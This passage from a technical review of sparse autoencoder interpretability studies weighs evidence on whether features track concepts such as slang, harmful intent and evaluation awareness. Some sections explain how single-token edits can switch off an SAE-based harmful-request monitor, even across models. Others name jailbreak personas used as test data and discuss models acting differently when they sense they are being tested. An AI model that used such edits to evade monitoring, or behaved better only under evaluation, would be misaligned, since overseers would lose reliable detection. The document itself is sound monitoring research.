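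Neurons that don't individually distinguish a word's senses may still carry information about them together. In one test, classifiers using only such neurons identified the sense 41.9 percent of the time, which the paper describes as near chance. In another, on Wikipedia sentences with 20 ambiguous nouns, they reached 83.6 percent, compared with 89.8 percent for classifiers using the most sense-selective neurons. Some of that accuracy may come from guessing the more common sense. Still, the result is a reason to compare SAE features with a dense probe before concluding that a model fails to distinguish two senses.

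### Slang and literal uses of the same words

Researchers can also use sense pairs to search for features. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for features of informal language by comparing slang and literal uses of the same words. In one English pair, one sentence calls a movie "straight fire" and the other mentions a big fire in London.

The researchers collected 8,621 uses of 130 English, 18 Hebrew and 15 Russian terms from sources such as film subtitles, forums and social media. Some uses already had labels, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labeled the rest as slang or literal. The researchers studied the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs of 131,072 features at layers 9 and 20. They recorded which features were active on the tokens of each target term, then ranked the features by the percentage of slang tokens on which each fired minus the percentage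 of literal tokens on which it fired.

The table shows how often three of the layer-20 features fired on slang and on literal uses:

| Feature | English: slang / literal | Hebrew: slang / literal | Russian: slang / literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35440 | 59.9% / 7.8% | 24.0% / 2.8% | 28.8% / 1.3% |
| 93521 | 40.7% / 1.0% | 13.4% / 0.3% | 43.0% / 1.0% |
| 28165 | 40.4% / 23.1% | not in the top ten | not in the top ten |

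In English, feature 35440 separates the senses fairly well and feature 28165 separates them poorly, although both are in the top ten. Treated as on-off detectors, they have AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.59. With equal numbers of slang and literal uses, 88 percent of the tokens that activate feature 35440 would be slang, compared with 64 percent for feature 28165. Even feature 35440 misses two fifths of the English slang tokens.

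The feature's lower sensitivity in Hebrew and Russian may partly come from counting each token as a separate observation. The model splits target terms in these languages into almost two tokens on average, so a feature that fired only on the last token of each slang term would have a sensitivity of only a little over 50 percent.

The design also doesn't fully control for words, because a term that has both slang and literal uses may still make up a larger share of the slang uses than of the literal uses. One Hebrew term accounts for 26.6 percent of the Hebrew slang uses. If it made up 5 percent of the literal uses, a detector of that one word would score about 22 points, close to the highest value in the Hebrew list. In English, no term accounts for more than 5.7 percent of the slang uses, so a single word can't explain the 52-point difference for feature 35440. Calculating the difference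 for each term and averaging the results would remove the problem.

### Features shared across languages

A detector of one Hebrew word is unlikely to rank highly in English and Russian too, so overlap between the languages is further evidence. Nine features at layer 9 and ten at layer 20 were among the 100 highest-ranked in all three languages. Kialy and colleagues shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times, and the overlap then averaged 0.74 features, with a maximum of seven. The actual overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the listed features, 209 at layer 9 and 210 at layer 20, appeared in only one language.

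Shuffling the labels removes every difference between slang and literal uses, so the test can't show which difference the shared features track. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the two uses can also differ in meaning, topic and emotion. Slang such as "fire" often expresses a strong opinion. A feature for enthusiastic praise would separate the praised movie from the fire in London, but it should also activate on praise without slang, such as "The committee judged her performance outstanding."

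Steering provides some evidence that the features concern informality in particular. The researchers averaged the directions of the ten shared layer-20 features and added the result to the model's activations while it completed 20 openings such as "In my opinion, the movie was." GPT-4o-mini then rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. Steering toward informality lowered the ratings in all three source languages and in six others: German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic. In these six, the average rating fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal.

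Random features did not have this effect. In a separate test, the correlation between steering strength and formality was −0.79 in English and −0.74 in German for the shared features. For five sets of ten random features, it averaged 0.01 in English and −0.06 in German. The ratings are less certain, since GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.62 overall but only 0.37 in Russian, and humans rated no completions in five of the six new languages.

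Producing more slang words would also lower formality, and the two highest-ranked shared features promote words such as "dudes," "homie" and "swag." However, steering toward informality produced Russian and Hebrew expressions as well as English ones. When steered toward formality, the model completed "Yo, that party was" with a polite remark about having fun and meeting interesting people. That completion is positive but not casual, which fits a representation of informality better than one of praise. The experiment steered with ten features together, so it doesn't show that any one of them tracks informality by itself.

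### What a change of sense leaves open

Passing a sense test rules out a pure word detector, but a feature can pass by responding to nearby words. Using those words is not a fault in itself, since they are how a reader knows which sense is meant. The problem is a feature that responds to the nearby words whether or not the target word is there. To check for this, a researcher could change the context and the target word separately:

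| | Ambiguous word | Other word |
|---|---|---|
| **River context** | After the river rose, the bank was gone. | After the river rose, the shop was gone. |
| **Money context** | After the scandal broke, the bank was gone. | After the scandal broke, the shop was gone. |

A feature for river banks should fire on the word "bank" in the top left sentence, but not on "bank" or "shop" in the others. A detector of the word "bank" would fire in both sentences on the left, and a feature for rivers or floods might fire in both at the top. A test with only the two "bank" sentences can't distinguish a feature for river banks from one for rivers or floods.

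For many concepts, changing a word's sense is too easy a test. The phrase "a pianist of great promise" would identify a feature that merely detects the word "promise." But it wouldn't distinguish a feature for broken promises from one for any act of promising, because both would stay inactive. Distinguishing them requires a sentence in which someone keeps a promise. Other cues have no second sense, such as "First, I need to," the phrase that activated one of the supposed reasoning features.

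Sense tests also measure sensitivity only on texts that contain the chosen word. A feature that fires on river banks only when the word "bank" appears could pass all of these tests and still fail to fire on "They pulled the canoe out of the water and onto the grass."

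## The same meaning in different words

A feature for river banks should fire on the sentence about the canoe pulled onto the grass, which contains neither "river" nor "bank." Such texts belong in the cell of the two-by-two table where the concept is present and its typical words are absent. Researchers can produce them by paraphrasing a text, translating it or changing its script. If the candidate feature doesn't fire on the new version, it may depend on the original words. But the new version may also have lost the concept, or the SAE may represent the concept there with other features.

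### One language in two alphabets

Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Karne used this rule to change the letters of a text while keeping every word. The 300 test sentences came from news, children's books and travel guides, and professionals translated them into Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases. Native speakers accepted 96 percent of the English paraphrases, 91 percent of the Russian and 71 percent of the Serbian, and corrected the rest.

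For each text, Karne recorded the features active at the last token in all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B, then computed the Jaccard overlap $J$ between versions. If two texts activate equally many features, the share of one text's features that also fire on the other is $2J/(1+J)$, which gives the last column here:

| Texts compared | Mean Jaccard overlap | Features that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | 0.73 | 84% |
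| English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase differ in alphabet and wording, so a detector of an English word can't account for their overlap. This overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The general pattern also held in two smaller Gemma 3 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with SAEs from a different group. This is good evidence that many features respond to something more abstract than vocabulary. Some of the overlap could still come from numerals, quotation marks or the form of a question, which survive translation but are usually missing from an unrelated sentence.

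### From the whole set to a single feature

High overlap doesn't show which features carried over. With about 22 features active on each text, an overlap of 0.57 means that roughly 16 of them also fired on the Russian paraphrase, while about 5 would fire on an unrelated Russian sentence. A researcher testing whether a feature tracks disease could find an overlap of 0.57 even if that feature never carries over, because others, such as features for news reports and for the end of a sentence, always do.

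Overlap is also a coarse measure of meaning. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) computed it between the names of categories and their members, such as "bird" with "hawk" and "penguin." The overlap had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how typical each member is.

Karne therefore tested single features in a second experiment. The candidates had fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and their Neuronpedia labels described content instead of spelling or language. Karne then counted how often each one stayed silent on other versions of the same sentence:

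| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

These features largely follow the content of a sentence. At layer 53, they fired on 65 percent of the Serbian Cyrillic versions but on only 4 percent of unrelated sentences in the same script. At layer 16, they were much less specific, firing on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences.

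The difference between the two Serbian scripts is harder to explain if the features track only concepts. At layer 53, the features missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as Latin text containing the same words (95 percent interval 1.23 to 1.48). Karne suggests that features work best on the forms the model saw most in training. Web pages contain far more English and Russian than Serbian, and an estimated 70 percent of written Serbian uses Latin script.

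Karne also reports that the features missed Serbian up to four times as often as reworded English. This comparison favors English, because every candidate feature had already fired on the English original. At layer 53, the miss rate for Serbian is only about twice the rate for Russian, which has a similar advantage. Karne therefore treats the measured language gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer because neither version was used to select the features.

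The selection also makes the English figures look better than they would for an ordinary feature, because it had already excluded any feature that fired on the English sentence but not on the Russian paraphrase. The overlap of 0.63, measured without this filter, implies that about 23 percent of the features active on an English sentence don't fire on its paraphrase. Some of those features track wording or grammar, so they shouldn't fire on it.

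Karne then examined 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's top-activating examples in 92 percent of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58 percent. One feature labelled "historical events" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about a photographer who died in a hospital, though by its label it should not have fired on any version. Another feature, labelled "mice", missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about diabetic mice, which is a clear failure at the position where Karne measured it.

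So the table measures how consistently a feature fires across versions of a sentence, not how often its label is right. The 58 percent can't correct the miss rates, because Karne didn't make the same check on the sentences where the features fired. The check is also small, and Karne made all the judgments alone, knowing which script each feature had missed.

The reading position may account for some of the misses. Neuronpedia's examples show a feature firing on any token, while Karne recorded activations only at the last one. The "mice" feature could have fired on the Serbian word for mice and stopped firing by the end of the sentence. The distance between the word and the last token is also greater in Cyrillic, where the model splits an average sentence into 45 tokens, compared with about 40 in Latin script and 26 in English. Karne found that the difference in token count explained only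 3 percent of the variation in overlap between the scripts, but that result concerns whole feature sets averaged over layers, and single features at layer 53 might behave differently. Recording the maximum activation on the sentence's own tokens alongside the last-token value would help show whether the reading position caused the misses.

### Similar texts without a written label

Karne's hand check shows a general difficulty with testing sensitivity. If a researcher writes new texts from a label and the feature doesn't fire on them, the label may be wrong or the feature may be insensitive. The sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues uses no written labels. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new texts using only passages on which the feature had fired, cut to ten tokens on either side of the activating one. Ten of the 15 passages were the feature's strongest examples, and the other five came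 from a sample weighted toward strong activations. The model wrote all the new texts for a feature in one response, which produced more variety than separate requests did.

In early trials, adding an automatically generated description of the feature to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it. Tian and colleagues attribute this to descriptions that were too general. For example, a feature for one kind of sports result might be labeled "sports," and many texts written from that label should not activate it.

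Tian and colleagues found that even some interpretable features often failed this test, and that sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The decline remained when the researchers controlled for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested. The filters mentioned earlier may affect this comparison, because they removed about half of the sampled features in the smaller dictionaries and four fifths in the largest.

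A high score on this test doesn't rule out a word detector, because texts similar to the examples often contain the same word. In the paper's illustration, every text, original or generated, includes "watermelon," so a feature that only detects this word would have a sensitivity of 100 percent. The researchers checked for copied phrases and found that a generated text and an original were less likely to share five or more tokens in a row than two originals were. The contexts are therefore new, but the word that the feature detects can still appear in them. To test for the same meaning in different words, the prompt would also have to forbid the feature's most activating words, and human readers would have to confirm that the concept was still there.

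### When a narrower feature takes over

A feature can also miss cases because of how SAEs trade accuracy against sparsity. Chanin and colleagues studied this with a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. In an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, one feature fired on most tokens beginning with S and seemed to represent "starts with S." It did not fire on "short," although the model could spell the word and a dense probe could detect its first letter from the activations. A feature that fires on forms of "short" was active instead.

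To find which feature carried the information about the letter, the researchers then switched off features one at a time while the model named the first letter of "short." Switching off the feature for "short" had by far the largest effect. This feature's direction aligned with the probe's only about a fifth as closely as the S feature's did, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" information. When they removed the part of its direction that aligned with the probe, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The feature for "short" had replaced the S feature as the source of first-letter information for this one word, which the researchers call feature absorption.

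A small calculation shows why training favors this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" correspond to two directions $p$ and $c$ of length 1, at right angles to each other. On the word "short," the activation is $p + c$. An SAE can reconstruct it perfectly in two ways:

$$p + c = 1 \cdot p + 1 \cdot c \qquad \text{or} \qquad p + c = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

On the left, two features are active and the sparsity penalty is proportional to $1 + 1 = 2$. On the right, one feature with a merged direction is active and the penalty falls to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE never has to represent the direction $c$ alone, so merging the two directions does not reduce accuracy.

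Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four known features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one. They then made a narrow feature, present in 5 percent of inputs, occur only alongside a broad one, present in 25 percent. The SAE's version of the broad feature then fired only in the 20 percent of inputs where the narrow one was absent. Its sensitivity was therefore 80 percent, even though the concept was fully present in every input it missed.

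Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, several hundred in all, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably understates absorption, because it counts a case only when the main features do not activate at all and one other feature clearly has the largest effect on the answer.

Their evidence concerns spelling, but the same logic applies wherever one concept includes another. For example, every broken treaty is a broken promise. If an SAE has a feature for broken treaties, that feature could absorb the general broken-promise feature, which would then fire on unpaid debts and missed appointments but not on broken treaties. A researcher who tested the general feature on broken treaties would be right that it misses them, but might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat them as broken promises.

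### Adjectives that switch features off

Absorption involves a narrower concept, but features can also disappear after a change that seems to add information and remove none. Bolik and colleagues put a noun into a fixed sentence, such as "This is a shovel," and then added up to five compatible adjectives for properties such as color, size and condition. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for "shovel" should remain active and those for "yellow" should join them. With $F_0$ as the set of features active on the noun alone and $F_k$ as the set active on the same noun after $k$ adjectives, the share of features lost is

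$$R_k = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}$$

If "shovel" activates 20 features by itself and 8 of them are inactive on "shovel" in "yellow shovel," the loss is 40 percent. Across 200 nouns with their adjectives, the loss was typically 20 to 60 percent and grew as the researchers added adjectives. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, and models of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results.

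Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption explains most of this. They found similar losses in Matryoshka SAEs, whose training encourages broad features to stay active alongside narrow ones. This is suggestive, but Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption and may not eliminate it. Karne's study also used Matryoshka SAEs, so absorption may explain less of the Serbian result than it would with other types of SAE.

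In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer when the researchers applied the same SAE there. Of these, about 80 percent had values near zero at the noun before the SAE applied its activation threshold, and few had strongly negative values. In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature just below its threshold outputs zero, just like one that doesn't match at all. Recording the values before the threshold can therefore show whether the match weakened or disappeared.

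The loss rate probably overstates how much of the concept disappears. Without an adjective, the prompt may activate features for a noun directly after "a," and those should switch off when an adjective separates the two. The lost features had slightly lower interpretability scores than the ones that stayed, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Comparing the effect of "yellow" with that of a word that adds almost no meaning, as in "This is a certain shovel," would help separate changes in meaning from changes in position and grammar.

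### One feature or several

When a feature misses a paraphrase, a researcher can check whether a group of features does better. Chanin and colleagues did this by training a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. For the letter L, one feature fired on words with a capital L and another on words with a lowercase l, and using both clearly improved accuracy. For N, adding a second feature made little difference.

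A larger group of features will usually catch more cases, but its false positives also add up. Suppose one feature catches 80 percent of broken promises and fires by mistake on 0.5 percent of other texts. If one text in a thousand contains a broken promise, 14 percent of the texts on which the feature fires will contain one. If a group of ten such features catches every broken promise but their false positives never coincide, the false positive rate rises to 5 percent and precision falls from 14 percent to 2 percent. A classifier that weighs the features can do better than flagging a text whenever any of them fires, but it can also learn the vocabulary of its training texts. It therefore needs a test on new wording, just as a single feature does, and the paraphrases that prompted the search for more features can't serve as that test.

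If a group of SAE features detects the concept in new wording but the single feature fails, the SAE has information about the concept, but not only in that feature. The group may be enough for someone who wants to monitor a model, but the result doesn't justify naming the single feature after the whole concept, because anyone who reads that feature alone will miss part of the concept. If a dense probe succeeds where even the group fails, the SAE may have lost the information or spread it over more features than the group includes.

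### Texts chosen to change the reading

Paraphrases and added adjectives test a feature on fairly normal language. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, instead searched for the changes that would affect an SAE most. Each search could replace or add only a single token, and it had one of four goals:

- to make the set of active features as different as possible from the original
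- to make that set resemble the set for an unrelated text
- to switch a particular feature on or off, without reference to another text
- to switch a particular feature on or off to match an unrelated text

The experiments covered SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B, with texts including harmful requests, news headlines and film reviews. The researchers added "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the features at the end. For harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B, the searches reduced the overlap with the original features to about 20 to 30 percent and could nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text. More than 60 percent of the selected single features changed state, and about 90 percent did when the goal was to switch them off. Only attempts to switch on the least active features without reference to another text consistently failed. Many of those may be dead features,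 which never fire.

The model's activations seemed much more stable. Li and colleagues trained dense probes to detect one broad property in each set of texts, such as whether a request was harmful. The probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often on the altered texts than on the originals. The researchers also read some of the model's summaries of the texts and found that the replaced word rarely affected the summaries. They conclude that the SAE's readings are more fragile than the model's representation of the text.

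This comparison favors the probes, because the searches were designed to change the SAE's readings, not to fool a probe. A probe might fail just as often if the search targeted it. Each probe also detected only one broad property, whereas an SAE feature can concern a detail. If someone replaces "knife" with "rope" in a violent request, the request is still harmful, but a feature for knives should switch off. The summaries offer some evidence about behavior, but the paper doesn't measure whether the altered texts changed the model's answers or refusals.

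Small changes to a text often change its meaning a lot, although the framework assumes they don't. Replacing "never" with "duly" in "He promised to repay the loan and never did" removes the broken promise. Conversely, one added word can introduce the concept a feature tracks, as in the token injection tests. The success rates for single features therefore count an unknown number of correct responses as successes.

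Ordinary synonyms had a much weaker effect. For each text, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions that each replaced one word with a synonym. On average, 66 to 73 percent of the original feature set remained active, but none of the selected single features changed state in any of the five SAEs tested. Among active features, the researchers had selected those that fired most strongly, whose activation would have to drop the most before they switched off. The test provides little evidence about weaker features, or about replacing every telling word at once. Still, the strongest features survived a change of wording that disturbed the rest of the set, which is the reverse of the problem with Karne's overlaps.

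### Whether a failure on optimized text counts

How much such failures matter depends on what is claimed about the feature. If a company uses a feature to detect harmful requests, people who want to evade detection have a reason to look for the one word that switches it off. The feature then has to work in the worst case as well as on ordinary text. Li and colleagues also found that some altered texts affected the SAEs of other models, though less strongly, so an attacker might not need access to the monitored model.

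If the claim is that a feature tracks a concept in ordinary text, how often the feature fails matters more than whether it ever fails. In a 15-token text with a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 1.5 million ways to replace one token. If only one replacement in 100,000 switches the feature off, a thorough search could find 15 that do, but a random replacement would almost never switch it off. Most of those 1.5 million texts are also nonsense that no one would write.

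Failures on readable text deserve more weight than failures on unreadable text. A language model searching for counterexamples to reasoning features wrote normal sentences and often found failures in the first or second round, which suggests that similar failures would be common in ordinary use. Optimized text can provide the same kind of evidence if readers agree that it is natural and still contains the concept.

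Optimized failures can also point to a lexical confound. If a feature for harmful requests switches off whenever the search removes the word "bomb," but rarely after any other replacement, it probably depends on that word. The researcher can then test the feature on ordinary requests about explosives that don't contain the word.

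## Harmful intent, awareness of being tested, and wrong answers

Paraphrasing a text or changing one word leaves its source the same. But a detector used to monitor a model for harmful requests also needs to work on requests that come from other sources, use other formats or are disguised in other ways. Researchers have compared features or classifiers across sources and formats for three safety-related concepts: harmful intent, a model's awareness that someone is testing it, and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

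### Harmful requests from new sources

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features can detect harmful intent in user prompts. They compared dense probes with sparse probes, classifiers that use only one or a few SAE features. They expected the sparse probes to work better on new kinds of text, because a classifier with few inputs is less able to learn accidental cues. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

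The researchers made the task harder in two ways. They added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to comply, to some harmful requests. They also placed harmful-sounding text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, which made hard negatives. The test set used different sources, jailbreaks and harmless tasks from the training set:

| | Training and validation | Test on new sources |
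|---|---|---|
| Prompts | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only seem toxic, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Two role-play prompts, a "cocky genius" persona, a computer-generated suffix | An "evil confidant" persona, a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Harmless tasks | Count the words, ignore one numbered instruction | Repeat the text in capitals, list synonyms |

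There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 test examples. All the probes used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

The dense probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the new sources, so it can't have made many errors on the hard negatives. If hard negatives made up a tenth of the harmless test prompts, the probe could have ranked them above harmful prompts in at most about 1 percent of comparisons between the two.

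Single features did much worse and didn't fit the training set well. Probes with about 20 features fit it and worked on validation examples from the same sources, but they were clearly worse than the dense probe on the new sources. The researchers had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap, and the best single feature then came close to the dense probe in some cases.

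The SAE itself lost some of the relevant information. The researchers trained another probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and measured how far its AUROC fell below that of the dense probe:

| SAE | Training | Held-out examples from the same sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On the training sources, the loss in performance was barely noticeable. On new sources, the probe for the original SAE misranked about one pair in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for the dense probe. A validation set drawn from the training sources would have shown almost none of this difference.

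### A feature for question marks

In an early version of the data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to track question marks. The researchers then noticed that Alpaca contained questions, while HarmBench contained only instructions. The two collections also differed in other formatting, such as a bracket at the end of a prompt. The researchers removed these differences before running the experiments described above.

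This discovery complicates the comparison between the two kinds of probe. The researchers found the confound by looking at SAE features, but the dense probe benefited from the cleaner data too. Without the cleaning, the dense probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on new sources.

Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations for why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. The SAE may have learned the right concepts imprecisely, or it may lack some of them. Finally, the SAE may represent accidental cues as clearly as the real signal, so limiting a probe to a few features doesn't stop it from relying on those cues. They suspect a mixture of these.

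They concluded that their SAEs had not found the concepts needed for this task. This result and negative results from other projects led the team to give less priority to basic SAE research. They still consider SAEs useful for exploring unexpected model behavior and finding problems in datasets.

### Objections to the DeepMind test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs break activations down into clear concepts, because even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that transfer better than dense ones. He thinks it tests the more general idea that classifiers are more reliable when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, replied that he would have accepted a result slightly below the dense probe's, but that such a large gap suggests the SAEs missed the right concepts.

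Marks's objection weakens the case against SAEs in general, but it doesn't support the claim that a single feature tracks harmful intent. For that claim to hold, the feature must separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, regardless of how well a dense probe does. Even the best feature in these SAEs usually separated them poorly.

A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues argues that the model may have its own concept, which the commenter calls "schmarmful intent," that closely but not perfectly matches the human labels. A feature could track this concept exactly and still score worse than a dense probe trained on the labels. The commenter suggests testing whether features predict the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses.

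This is a reasonable defense of the feature, but not of the name "harmful intent." Jailbreaks could help test whether the name fits, because a successful one makes the model answer a request that is still harmful. If the feature switches off whenever a jailbreak works, it may track whether the model classifies the request as harmful or whether it will refuse. If the feature stays on, it fits the human definition better.

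### One hundred and thirteen other tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with dense classifiers on 113 tasks, mostly using Gemma 2 9B. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and the DeepMind one, so the two studies aren't fully independent. For each task, the team ranked features by difference of means and trained a classifier on the top 16 or 128. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods, and choosing the best method by validation score, improved results on test data. An SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly when SAE probes were added.

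The researchers also made eight tests by altering text, for example translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Dense probes generally did better on these too. The best feature for detecting the phrase "living room" didn't track the concept across languages. Its AUROC was 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations. It was more active on the English phrase than on translations into 15 other languages, and it did not fire on the French one at all.

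Accidental cues explained only part of the losses on altered text. The researchers had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then removed the less relevant ones. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on a task about whether a sentence answers a question. These gains were much smaller than the losses from altering the text, so even the relevant features transferred poorly.

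In another task, telling human writing from ChatGPT text, a single feature had an AUROC of 0.82 on test examples but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers had measured features at the last token, and the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. Adding a full stop to the human texts could make the feature useless for telling them apart. The test examples hadn't been used to choose the feature, but they came from the same dataset and had the same difference in endings.

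This problem can be found without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it, too, was most active on punctuation.

### Benchmark questions and awareness of being tested

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better in the test than in ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and often look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions have a recognizable format, often with lettered options, so the probe may learn only the format.

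Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and purpose separately. The evaluation prompts were benchmark questions and the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test. The deployment prompts were user requests, some of which a language model rewrote as benchmark questions. Devbunova trained dense probes on Llama 3.1 8B and recorded how many prompts of each kind they classified as evaluation:

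| Training data | Benchmark questions | Test dialogues | User requests | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the usual data tracked benchmark formatting almost completely. Rewriting user requests in a formal style without that formatting had almost no effect, so formatting mattered more than tone.

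Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four kinds learned the underlying concept, but this is less certain because its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. The opening line of a dialogue gives little sign that anyone is testing the model, so a score of 100 percent suggests the probe may have recognized the dialogue dataset instead. Testing the probe on conversational evaluations from another source would help settle the question.

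### What the prompt groups did to the feature ranking

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's prompts in a small SAE analysis of Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. They computed a probe direction by subtracting the average activation on deployment text from the average on evaluation text. They compared this direction with that of every SAE feature, and the closest feature had a cosine similarity of 0.198.

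This cosine is higher than chance but low. The model's activations have 1,152 dimensions, and the closest of 16,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.12 with the probe. An equally weighted sum of 25 orthogonal features would have a cosine of 0.20 with each, so the result suggests that the probe combines many features. It doesn't rule out a feature that tracks evaluation, because the probe direction may also reflect a good deal of formatting.

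The researchers also ranked features by the difference of means between evaluation and deployment prompts. Three of the features that were more active on evaluation prompts had these means in each group:

| Prompts | Context | Feature 134 | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 34.9 | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Test dialogues | Evaluation | 49.3 | 44.6 | 0.04 |
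| User requests | Deployment | 44.1 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| User requests in a formal style | Deployment | 37.1 | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 33.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| The same, in a formal style | Deployment | 27.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Feature 547 had the largest difference, with an overall mean of 23.1 on evaluation prompts and 15.9 on deployment prompts. Yet its highest mean was on a deployment group, the formal user requests. It ranked first because it was very active on one of the two evaluation groups but on only one of the four deployment groups. Among prompts in benchmark format, its activation hardly differed between evaluation and deployment. A different mix of prompts could have reversed its ranking.

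Feature 15800 has a clearer meaning. The output words it promotes include "Statements" and "enunciado," Spanish for a statement or the text of an exam problem. It fired on original benchmark questions but much less on user requests in the same format, so it responds to more than layout. However, it barely fired on the test dialogues. It may track the wording of exam questions, which is narrower than awareness of being tested.

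Feature 134 was slightly more active on evaluation prompts in both formats, but its activation also changed with format and style.

Nayan and colleagues report that most features with large differences correspond to formatting when decoded into output words. Their appendix lists the six features with the largest differences but gives the words for only two of them, 547 and 15800. Feature 547 promotes unused tokens with no clear meaning. Two features whose directions matched the evaluation side of the probe promote digits and capital letters. Many benchmark questions call for a number or an answer letter, so such features might help the model answer in the right form whether or not it represents the question as a test.

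The paper does offer evidence that models represent evaluation in some form. In Gemma 2 9B, a dense probe trained on questions about whether the model was under developer oversight kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on altered versions. But all three kinds of alteration only added instructions before or after the question, so a probe that relied on the question's wording could still have scored well. The SAE analysis, which the researchers call exploratory, covers only one small model, Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. A probe on that model reached 0.745 on Devbunova's prompts at its best layer but averaged 0.462 across layers.

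### Features that predict wrong answers

Other researchers have looked for features behind a model's factual errors. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, ranked features by how strongly they pushed Gemma 2 9B directly toward a wrong answer and away from the correct one:

$$C_i = s_i\, d_i \cdot (u_{wrong} - u_{correct})$$

Here $s_i$ is the feature's activation, $d_i$ is its direction, and $u$ is the vector the model uses to score each answer token. They trained a classifier on the top 100 features to detect errors and described these features as "mechanistically responsible" for the errors.

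Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, adapted this method to multiple-choice questions and checked what else the features responded to. They used eight datasets and two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters. They split the questions into discovery (60 percent), validation (20 percent) and test (20 percent) sets. They presented each question in three templates and several answer orders, which made almost 1.5 million prompts.

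They gave each feature an artifact score based on four measures:

- how much its activation depended on the letter of the correct answer
- how much it depended on the prompt template
- how much it changed when the answers were in a different order
- how closely it followed the question's topic, length or wording

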